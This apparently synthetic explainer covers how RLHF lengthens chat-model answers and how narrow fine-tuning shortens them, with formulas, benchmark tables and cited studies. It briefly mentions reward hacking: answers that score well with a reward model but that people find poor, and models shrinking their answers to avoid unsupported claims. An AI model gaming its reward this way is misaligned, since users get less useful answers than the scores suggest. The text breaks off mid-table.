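# Whether narrow fine-tuning erodes the helpful answering style of RLHF-trained models, and what happens to answer length

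## How RLHF and supervised fine-tuning shape an assistant's answers

A chat model answers a plain question in several organised paragraphs because its developers trained it to. Part of that training is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes answers, a second model scores them by how much people would probably like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many organisations then train the finished chat model further on their own data, such as a hospital's question-and-answer pairs. This later step is normally supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). SFT can change how the model answers requests unrelated to the new data, and the most visible change is often that answers get much shorter. Researchers have only partly settled how general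 this effect is and what causes it.

### From text predictor to assistant

Developers begin with pretraining: they train a neural network to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ for a continuation and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$. The model gives the continuation the probability

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1}),$$

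with one factor for each token, given the prompt and the tokens already in place. Nothing here favours being useful. In an example from RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a model fresh from pretraining meets a question about the capital of France and carries on with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, which is a perfectly good continuation of a list of questions.

SFT turns this text predictor into something that answers. Developers collect prompts with good answers, wrap them in a chat template (fixed markers that show whose turn it is) and minimise

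$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's tokens before position $t$. This is the pretraining loss, except that it is computed only on the answer's tokens and not on the prompt's. The loss falls when the model puts more probability on the exact next token of the given answer. Putting more probability on a different answer does not lower the loss, even if a reader would like that answer just as well. The loss also has no term for prompts outside the dataset $D$.

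An answer ends when the model produces a special stop token or reaches any length cap the operator has set. If the model gave the stop token the same probability $h$ at every position, answers would average $1/h$ tokens, so raising $h$ from 0.3% to 3% would shorten the average answer from about 330 tokens to about 33. Real stop probabilities vary from close to zero in mid-sentence to high after a closing line, but the calculation illustrates how a small absolute change in stop probability can make answers much shorter.

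Intervening directly on the stop token confirms its connection to answer length. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) lengthened a model's replies simply by blocking the stop token until after the 150th token. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) shortened the output of models caught in repetitive loops by raising the token's score. At the end of a loop, the stop token was already among the five most likely candidates in 87.5% of cases. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) found that networks trained to predict the stop token tracked the length of their output in their internal states, while otherwise identical networks trained without it did not.

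SFT can change answer length only through the stop token's probability. A penalty on the number of tokens would have almost no effect, because during SFT the model is always continuing the given answer, so small changes to the weights don't change the count. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) points out that the penalty's gradient is zero almost everywhere, and proposes raising the stop token's probability at every position past a chosen budget instead. Ordinary SFT on short answers unintentionally does something similar. The effect may also depend on whether the loss is summed or averaged over each answer's tokens. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026), a study of chat models that learn new facts by fine-tuning, averages it. If the stop token counts as one of those tokens, it carries ten times as much weight in a 30-token answer as in a 300-token one.

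Some models have two tokens that can end an answer, one for the end of a turn and one for the end of a text. A model and its teacher can both accept either token but put most of their stopping probability on different ones. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) found that this mismatch disrupted stopping. Fine-tuning with the wrong end marker could therefore change answer length for reasons that have little to do with style.

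### Preferences and reinforcement learning

SFT trains a model to copy examples. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model can imitate good summaries without anyone having defined a good summary, whereas RLHF tries to infer the criterion behind people's judgements and then optimises for it.

The criterion comes from comparisons. For Llama 2-Chat, Meta's open chat model, annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different versions of the model, picked one and marked how much better it was. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, count more than 1.4 million such comparisons. From these, developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its loss on a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ is

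$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Touvron and colleagues also demanded a wider gap for pairs that annotators had rated far apart, and they trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model to maximise

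$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the expected reward of answers that the model itself writes. The reward model scores each answer as a whole, so training can raise the score through better content, tidier formatting or greater length, depending on which of these the reward model rewards. In practice, RLHF tends to lengthen answers. The second term penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the model at the start of this stage. KL divergence measures how far its probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Touvron and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 for their two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. They found the penalty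 useful for stability and against reward hacking, where answers score well with the reward model but people find them poor.

When a hospital uses plain SFT to train a chat model on its own question-and-answer pairs, no reward model scores the outputs, and no term in the loss keeps the model's answers to other questions close to what they were before.

The two methods also differ in where the training answers come from. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is organised around this difference. On-policy data are answers sampled from the model in its current state, while off-policy data come from people, other models or older versions of the same model. An on-policy update therefore corrects how the model continues half-finished answers that it produces itself, whereas an off-policy update trains it to continue half-finished answers it might never have reached.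 Reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the standard algorithm in RLHF, is on-policy, and SFT on a fixed dataset is off-policy.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular shortcut that needs no separate reward model. It takes a prompt with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

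The log-ratios serve as the reward, and each measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The loss falls as the preferred answer's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's. The answer pairs usually come from a fixed dataset, which makes the common form of DPO off-policy.

In DPO, both answers in a pair end with the stop token, so the loss raises the token's probability after the preferred answer and lowers it after the rejected one. Meta's developers suspected that this conflict was making their models repeat themselves at the end of answers or break off abruptly, so they excluded the stop token from the DPO loss for Llama 3 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Those models presumably learned where to stop mostly from SFT, on answers that averaged 310 tokens.

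### What the published recipes contain

"RLHF-trained" is a loose label, which affects nearly every result on this subject. Most open chat models are trained with some mixture of SFT, DPO and one or more kinds of reinforcement learning, and the mixture varies by model.

Llama 2-Chat comes closest to the textbook method, with SFT on 27,540 examples followed by five successive rounds of RLHF. Even here, RLHF and SFT overlap. Up to the fourth round, Meta used only rejection sampling, in which the model writes many answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and ordinary fine-tuning then trains the model on those answers. Meta added PPO after that. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated its own answers for rejection sampling, and the smaller models were fine-tuned on the best of them.

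The third version, trained only on samples from the second, got worse at rhyming poems, a small example of narrow training eroding an earlier skill. Mixing in the best samples from earlier versions fixed this. Touvron and colleagues judged the decline by eye and gave no figures.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 with six rounds of SFT followed by DPO, using a reward model to select many of the SFT answers. It also tried PPO but dropped it because DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. The published procedure is for the 405-billion-parameter model, but academic labs mostly fine-tune much smaller ones, whose training may have differed in detail.

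Qwen3 models were post-trained differently depending on their size. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages for the flagship models, two of them reinforcement learning. The last stage covered more than 20 tasks and used rule-based checks, comparisons with reference answers and a reward model trained on human preferences. Qwen3-4B did not go through these stages itself but was distilled from the flagships. It was trained first on answers they had written, then on its own answers, to match the teacher's next-token probabilities more closely.

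Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with SFT and then a variant of DPO, and finally merged it with an earlier checkpoint to recover performance on long documents. *SmolLM3* (2025), the company's full account of how it built the model, lists no reinforcement-learning stage. Some of the preference pairs were made without human judgement, by treating an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as preferred and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as rejected. Microsoft's model card for Phi-4-mini, *Phi 4 mini instruct*, lists only SFT and DPO. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) also describes DPO pairs for reasoning, but only for an experimental model outside the public release.

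Shi and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. According to the published recipes, none of these models was itself optimised by reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences, although Qwen3-4B acquired the effects of such training indirectly. When such a model loses its answering style after fine-tuning, it loses something produced by the whole post-training pipeline, and how much of that came from RLHF is unknown. Isolating RLHF's contribution would require applying the same narrow fine-tuning to two versions of one model, from before and after the reinforcement-learning stage, which few experiments do.

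### What makes fine-tuning narrow

A dataset can be narrow in its subject, in the format of its answers, or in who wrote them, and these vary independently.

- Subject: thousands of questions about energy engineering, with answers of every length and shape.
- Answer format: a trivia set that ranges over all of human knowledge and answers everything in one sentence.
- Author: essays, code and travel advice, long and short, all written by one other model.

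Real datasets tend to be narrow in several ways at once. One that Shi and colleagues used has 9,600 question-and-answer pairs from recent biomedical articles. The training answers in their study average about 30 tokens, against roughly 340 for the initial models' own answers to general instructions, and none of them came from the model being trained. If answers get shorter after training, any of these properties could be responsible. Separating their effects requires changing one property while holding the others fixed. One of the study's controls does this for authorship by keeping a set of general prompts and replacing the model's own answers with the ones that came with the dataset.

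Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to selected matrices, so that a matrix $W$ becomes $W+BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. For a square matrix of width 3,072 (the hidden size of Phi-4-mini) and a correction of rank 16, LoRA trains about 98,000 numbers instead of 9.4 million.

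LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so switching off its correction restores the initial model exactly. Microsoft relies on this in Phi-4-Multimodal, which adds LoRA modules for images and speech to a frozen Phi-4-mini and leaves its handling of pure text unchanged. The usual narrow fine-tune lacks this protection because its correction stays on for every request, even those unrelated to the fine-tuning task.

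### Measuring a helpful style

"Helpful style" has to become something countable before anyone can say that a model has lost it. Developers already treat it as several things: the Qwen team's instruction-following rewards cover content, format, length and structured output, with separate rewards for engagement and style on open-ended questions. For comparisons before and after fine-tuning, a workable breakdown is this:

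- length, in words or tokens, usually as a median over many prompts;
- detail, as the number of distinct facts, reasons or steps;
- formatting, as the share of answers with headings, lists or a final answer where a parser expects one;
- coverage, as the share of the request's parts that the answer deals with;
- instruction following, as the share of explicit instructions obeyed.

The usual test for the last of these is IFEval, a benchmark whose prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length, a required format or a restriction on letter case. One prompt asks for a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. SmolLM3 originally wrote a 155-word letter in lowercase. Shi and colleagues report that after SFT on the biomedical questions, it replied, "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The reply still urges someone to vote, but it is no longer a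 detailed letter. It fails IFEval because of the capital P, and the same eight words in lowercase would have met the instruction.

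## What RLHF does to answer length, and whether longer is more helpful

Few people would prefer SmolLM3's eight-word letter to its 155-word one. Most shortened answers are harder to judge, because RLHF tends to lengthen answers and some of the added length doesn't help the reader. If narrow fine-tuning removes only that part, the model loses very little.

### How much of the reward came from length

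Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how far the gains from RLHF depended on length. They ran PPO on 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings:

- WebGPT: long-form questions, where people chose between two answers.
- Stack: technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one.
- RLCD: conversations in which a model wrote both a helpful answer and a deliberately unhelpful one.

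They sorted the answers from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards only within each bucket. If $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall into bucket $b$, the reward gain that length does not explain is

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}}-\bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\right),$$

where $\bar r_b$ is the average reward in the bucket. Dividing this by the total reward gain gives the third row below.

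| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks. After ordinary PPO on WebGPT, few answers were as short as the SFT model's, so few length buckets contained answers from both models. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept lengths closer together, the share not due to length was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. Stack may be the exception because its SFT answers were already near the length limit, which left PPO little room to lengthen them.

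The last row comes from a blunter test. Singhal and colleagues threw away the learned reward model and rewarded each answer only for being close to a target length $L$:

$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|.$$

Models trained with a length-only reward beat the SFT model about as often as models trained on human or synthetic preferences did. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, and they may favour long answers. But such a bias can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the length-only model averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave 141 tokens and won 48%. Without the KL penalty, the length-only model wrote 167 tokens and won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetition, so the model has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. If so, even a reward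 that ignores content can lead the model to add some.

Four changes to PPO (a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty, rescaled rewards and leaving out overlong answers) often reduced the growth in length, but answers were still longer than the SFT model's in every run that trained successfully. The reward models were the main cause of the bias towards length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. This bias was much weaker in the preference data, where always picking the longer answer would have matched the labels only 56%, 60% and 63% of the time.

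The reward models had exaggerated a mild preference for longer answers. They gave the two answers in most training pairs nearly equal scores, which means that they had learned little from those pairs. The pairs with large score gaps were mostly easy ones in which the longer answer was preferred. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher.

Balancing the preference data by length had mixed results. On WebGPT, it left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation between reward and length barely changed. On Stack, the correlation disappeared, and PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203. The simulated judges preferred these to the ordinary PPO answers 57% of the time, so RLHF can improve answers while shortening them.

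### One question answered before and after preference training

*Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to Lambert's RLHF Book, shows two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" Both come from the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open chat model. The model wrote one after SFT and the other after a form of DPO designed to limit length.

The SFT answer has about 290 words in four plain paragraphs. The DPO answer has about 550, with a numbered list of five features, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. Lambert thinks the two answers contain similar information and differ mainly in structure, formatting and length.

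The DPO answer is a little better than that suggests. It explains the core of the method, which is that people compare pairs of outcomes and the system infers a reward function from their choices. The SFT answer mentions preferences only as one of several kinds of feedback. But one of the DPO answer's five features is a "feedback loop" that mostly repeats the introduction, and the answer leaves out the SFT answer's warning about reward hacking. Cutting it back to 290 words could make it better or worse, depending on whether the cuts removed the repetition or the explanation of the method.

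Lambert attributes the growth to people who judge answers quickly and often find longer ones more thorough and trustworthy. The strength of this tendency varies between datasets. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that preferred answers in Arena Human Preference averaged 1,055 tokens and rejected ones 624, while in HH-RLHF, an older dataset, the averages were 79 and 73.

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) notes that models trained with DPO may also write answers much longer than both the preferred and the rejected examples in their training data. One remedy is to divide each answer's log-ratio in the DPO loss by the answer's length, which shortened the average answer in the paper's experiments.

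### Correcting win rates for length

Language models used as judges also tend to choose longer answers. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, gives a model 805 instructions and has a judge compare each answer with one from a baseline model. The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, had a win rate of 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

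Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

$$P(m\text{ beats }b)=\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\text{std}(\ell_m-\ell_b)}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

The $\theta$ terms describe how good the model $m$ and the baseline $b$ are overall. The middle term depends on the difference between their answer lengths, $\ell_m-\ell_b$, and the tanh makes it level off when the difference is large. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and the $\psi$ values let difficulty affect the two models differently. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. The result estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long.

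This narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to 41.9% to 51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places.

The correction is less reliable for a model that has become terse, as models usually do after narrow fine-tuning. Dubois and colleagues tested an attack in which they cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters unless they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression without a penalty on large length coefficients raised it to 25.9%, because it attributed the bad results to shortness. Adding the penalty brought the figure down to 12.2%, still over three times the raw rate. The regression must also extrapolate when all of a model's answers are much shorter than the baseline's, because it has no pairs of similar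 length to fit. A good length-controlled score therefore doesn't rule out missing content.

The correction also does not remove every effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested.

Models trained on a judge's labels can pick up its bias too. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o with DPO on pairs where the larger model's answer counts as better, much like the pairs Hugging Face used for SmolLM3. Training on the GPT-4o labels led to answers about 200 characters longer.

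### Length as a training choice

Developers can counteract the tendency towards longer answers. Rufus-Air, Amazon's open recipe for post-training a 106-billion-parameter model, has eight stages, with RLHF last. Chang and colleagues noticed that final answers, excluding the model's reasoning, grew longer during SFT and the earlier reinforcement learning without becoming correspondingly more useful, so they added a linear length penalty to the RLHF stage. The penalty lowers an overlong answer's score only when its raw reward is positive.

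The model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended prompts, still rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the instruction-following and mathematics benchmarks that Chang and colleagues monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. An earlier stage of instruction-following training had reduced average response length from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600, while accuracy on IFBench, a harder benchmark similar to IFEval, rose from 63.8% to 77.8%.

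Chang and colleagues compare the model before and after the RLHF stage, so their scores can't isolate the effect of the penalty. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained the same models with and without length control. Their method multiplies the reward by

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\bar\ell$ is the average for answers sampled from the same prompt. With $\alpha=0.33$, the value they chose, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. Multiplying matters here. When Li and colleagues added a separate bonus for shortness instead, models could earn it whatever the quality of the answer, and performance collapsed.

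Training without length control doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on an earlier version of Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and raised its score from 77.2 to 90.6. With length control, the model scored 92.8 and averaged 1,178 tokens. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, training without length control nearly tripled the length of AlpacaEval answers, from 737 to 1,993 tokens, and lowered the score from 40.1 to 33.9. With length control, it scored 44.1 with 859 tokens. Modern reward models therefore still encourage longer answers, but in these experiments the length-controlled models scored higher with over a thousand fewer tokens per answer.

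Shortening answers can also reduce their quality, depending on the method. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, used three methods, including Li and colleagues', to cut total output, including reasoning, by about 30% relative to training without length control. This made outputs about a quarter shorter than the initial models'. Li and colleagues' method and another existing one kept only 68% to 76% of the quality gain from reinforcement learning, while Weng and colleagues' own method kept 98% to 102%. Their method gives a bonus for shortness only to answers whose quality is above average for their prompt.

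Total output length can be a misleading measure of style in reasoning models, so the reasoning trace and the final answer need separate counts. During RLHF for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), length grew quickly, but mostly in the reasoning trace, while the reward model judged only the final answer.

### Lost padding and lost content

A shorter answer may have lost padding, or it may have left out something the user needed. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare ordinary answers with altered ones, and even this automated judge's choices reflected the difference. Repeating an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers written to be comprehensive beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Hu and colleagues conclude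 that length affects the judge's choices mainly through how much information an answer contains.

They also compared versions of Tülu 2 from before and after DPO, first in the usual way and then against reference answers of similar length. DPO raised the win rate in both tests, but by less when the lengths were similar. Preference training therefore improves answers in some way besides making them longer, and a model could lose that improvement.

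Two invented examples illustrate the difference. In the first, a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. The initial model praises the question, says that boiling eggs is a useful skill, recommends 10 to 12 minutes in boiling water followed by cold water to stop the cooking, repeats the time in a summary and offers further help. After fine-tuning, the model answers, "Boil it for 10 to 12 minutes, then put it in cold water." This answer is far shorter but omits only padding.

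In the second example, also invented, a user who takes blood-pressure tablets asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache and what else might help. The initial model answers that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these tablets, and that certain combinations can harm the kidneys. It suggests paracetamol as the usual alternative and recommends checking with a pharmacist. After fine-tuning, the model answers, "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure." This is true, but it leaves out the kidney risk and what to take instead.

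A word count would treat these two cases alike. Other measurements separate them to varying degrees:

- Coverage is the most direct. An evaluator lists in advance what a good answer must contain and counts how much of it appears. The egg answer still has both its facts, while the ibuprofen answer has one of four.
- Correctness works well when a question has a single right answer, as in mathematics. It misses the ibuprofen case if it only checks whether the statements made are true.
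- Instruction following catches the loss only when the user stated a requirement. IFEval would register a missing third paragraph that the prompt had asked for, but neither invented question contains an instruction of that kind.
- Length-controlled preference helps in combination with the raw win rate. If the raw rate falls and the controlled rate holds steady, lost padding is the likelier explanation, subject to the weakness with very short answers.

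No single score measures every part of helpfulness. When Weng and colleagues trained GLM-4.7-Flash for quality alone, its judged score on hard prompts rose from 28.3 to 60.2, but its score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 53.0 to 40.1.

Measuring only correctness can favor answers that leave content out. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewarded models only for avoiding unsupported statements. In early runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, answers shrank sharply within a few steps, because writing fewer sentences was the safest way to avoid unsupported ones. In runs with Qwen3-4B, this reward raised factual grounding fastest, but coverage of what each prompt called for stayed at or below the initial model's level.

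## How much length and style change after fine-tuning

SmolLM3's eight-word letter is one of several cases in which answers became much shorter after fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues gave 120 IFEval prompts to three chat models before and after SFT on factual questions, and the median answer fell from 190 words to 20. In a larger March 2026 study of seven chat models, verbosity fell by more than a third in two model families and barely changed in another. Both studies compare each model with its own earlier version, which measures the size of the change well but does little to explain its cause.

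### Three small models and 9,600 facts

Shi and colleagues trained SmolLM3, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini on two datasets separately, for a total of six runs. The first dataset was the biomedical questions, whose source articles came out after all three models. The second was 9,600 pairs they built from technical documents about energy and engineering. Each run started from the released chat model, updated every weight, and made one pass through the data in 300 steps of 32 examples.

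One engineering question is how INGP, a graphics technique, renders scenes in real time. The training answers are short, averaging about 37 tokens in the engineering set and 22 in the biomedical set. The models did learn from them, since their accuracy on reworded questions about the same facts rose by 15 percentage points on average.

The general tests were fixed subsets of five benchmarks: IFEval, MATH-500 (competition mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, reasoning puzzles), HumanEval+ (short programming tasks) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects). The figures below are averages over the six runs.

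| | Median words before | Median words after | Accuracy change, points | Range over the six runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 190 | 20 | −44.9 | −61.7 to −33.3 |
| MATH-500 | 242 | 42 | −28.0 | −45.0 to −5.0 |
| BBH | 122 | 54 | −36.0 | −70.0 to −15.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 46 | 23 | −30.5 | −51.6 to −6.2 |
| MMLU | none | none | −0.4 | −2.1 to +2.8 |

The first four benchmarks require the model to write an answer, and accuracy on them fell by 35 points on average. MMLU is scored here by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options, so the model never writes anything. The stable MMLU score suggests that most of the models' knowledge survived, but it could be just as stable if they could no longer write a usable paragraph, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have thought the fine-tuning was harmless.

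The individual runs varied a good deal. Each cell gives accuracy before and after, in per cent.

| Model and training data | IFEval | MATH-500 | BBH | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, engineering | 71 → 20 | 71 → 36 | 74 → 53 | 52 → 34 |
| SmolLM3, biomedicine | 71 → 9 | 71 → 26 | 74 → 18 | 52 → 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, engineering | 81 → 38 | 67 → 62 | 66 → 41 | 59 → 31 |
| Qwen3-4B, biomedicine | 81 → 48 | 67 → 61 | 66 → 51 | 59 → 16 |
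| Phi-4-mini, engineering | 68 → 23 | 69 → 33 | 74 → 45 | 56 → 50 |
| Phi-4-mini, biomedicine | 68 → 33 | 69 → 28 | 74 → 4 | 56 → 20 |

All three models lost at least 33 points on IFEval with either dataset, so the effect is not limited to one model or subject. Results on the other benchmarks varied more. Qwen3-4B kept nearly all of its math score, while the other two models lost at least half of theirs. Training on the biomedical dataset, which had shorter answers, lowered HumanEval+ scores more in every model, but two of the three models lost less on IFEval with it than with the other dataset. Shi and colleagues ran standard fine-tuning only once for each combination of model and dataset, and HumanEval+ had just 64 problems, so small differences in scores mean little.

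Some of the lost accuracy comes from how the answers are presented. For BBH, a program searches each response for a final answer in an expected format. It found none in 96 of 1,620 responses before fine-tuning and in 721 after. A human reader might have found answers in some of those. But accuracy also fell among the answers the program could read, from 76% to 64%. This comparison is rough, because the questions with readable answers may have been easier or harder after fine-tuning than before.

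### What the short answers left out

SmolLM3's original letter to a friend about voting opened with a greeting and good wishes before getting to the election. Some of that is padding, but a greeting is part of what makes a text a letter, and the fine-tuned model's version has none. It is a single direct sentence, like the training answers, and is 5% of the original length.

IFEval could exaggerate losses like this one, because some of its instructions set a minimum number of words or paragraphs, which a terse model automatically fails. If those instructions caused most of the loss, it would be concentrated in instructions about length. Shi and colleagues sorted the 195 instructions in their 120 prompts by type and counted how many of each the models followed.

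| Kind of instruction | Number | Obeyed before | Obeyed after | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (words, sentences, paragraphs) | 32 | 59% | 48% | −11 |
| Format (sections, lists, JSON) | 36 | 90% | 35% | −55 |
| Opening or closing phrase | 13 | 90% | 13% | −77 |
| Content (placeholders, postscript) | 12 | 100% | 24% | −76 |
| Combination (repeat the prompt, give two answers) | 16 | 73% | 10% | −63 |
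| Response language | 5 | 100% | 33% | −67 |
| Letter case | 23 | 84% | 64% | −20 |
| Keywords | 44 | 82% | 51% | −31 |
| Punctuation | 14 | 91% | 81% | −10 |

Length instructions were among the least affected. The models had already been bad at following them, so compliance had less room to fall, and a one-sentence answer satisfies any upper limit. A one-sentence answer can also easily avoid commas. The models failed most often on instructions to include headed sections, a postscript or a second version of the answer, because these don't fit in one sentence. The figure for response language is based on only five instructions and deserves little weight.

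The user explicitly stated these requirements, so in terms of the ibuprofen example, the models were leaving out things the user needed.

### How closely failure follows length

Shi and colleagues also trained the three models with other methods, some of which preserve earlier behaviour better, and so had 60 fine-tuned models to compare. Models whose median answer length fell most, as a fraction of the initial model's, also tended to lose the most accuracy. Spearman's rank correlation between shortening and accuracy loss, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.77 on IFEval, 0.81 on MATH-500 and 0.84 on BBH.

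Those strong correlations don't establish that shortening caused the failures, because a gentler training method would preserve both length and accuracy even if neither affected the other. Six further models, trained with a replay variant, wrote mathematics solutions as long as the initial models' but still lost 4.3 points on MATH-500. Including them changes the correlations to 0.80, 0.73 and 0.74.

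The table covers only questions that the initial model answered correctly. It groups the fine-tuned models' answers by their length relative to the initial model's answer to the same question, and gives the share of each group that failed, pooled over the 60 models.

| Length relative to the initial answer | IFEval | MATH-500 | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 70% | 84% | 83% |
| 25–50% | 46% | 60% | 58% |
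| 50–80% | 29% | 34% | 35% |
| 80–125% | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| Over 125% | 49% | 37% | 46% |

Failures were common among answers that were longer than the initial model's as well as those that were shorter, so shortness can't be the whole problem. After standard SFT, answers were usually shorter, and on IFEval 63% were less than a quarter of their original length. The SFT models also failed fairly often when they wrote at the original length. On IFEval, 43% of these answers were failures, compared with 20% in the pooled figures, although there were only 28 of them.

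A direct link is plausible in mathematics. The evaluation switched off the models' separate reasoning mode, so any working had to appear in the answer itself, and a median of 42 words leaves little room for it. BBH prompts include three worked examples with full reasoning, which may be why BBH answers kept 44% of their original length while MATH-500 solutions kept 17% and IFEval answers 11%. But the benchmarks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

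### Seven models trained on law and medicine

The March 2026 study covers more models and more kinds of behaviour. Its researchers fine-tuned seven models with 4 billion to 80 billion parameters: three from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, two from Meta's Llama 3 and two from Google's Gemma 3. They trained each on legal data and separately on medical data, using SFT, DPO or both in sequence. Their 14,541-item test suite separately measures what a model can do, how it answers by default and how reliably it follows instructions.

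The SFT data was only partly narrow. Each mixture combined about 30,000 legal or medical examples with about 30,000 general ones, including coding, news and ordinary chat, which the researchers added to protect the models' general abilities. The legal examples were also more varied than a set of one-sentence facts, since they covered case law, document questions, summaries and practical legal reasoning. The results are therefore better evidence about specialist fine-tuning that mixes in general data than about narrow fine-tuning.

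The researchers measured length and formatting on 80 conversations from MT-Bench, a standard chat benchmark, and 188 opening prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured coverage by splitting reference answers into individual claims and having GPT-4o-mini check how many the model's answer included. The instruction-following score combines two benchmarks, IFEval and FollowBench. The table shows the percentage change from the initial score after SFT on the legal mixture, averaged over the models in each family.

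| | Gemma 3 | Llama 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | −39.3% | −35.8% | −3.4% |
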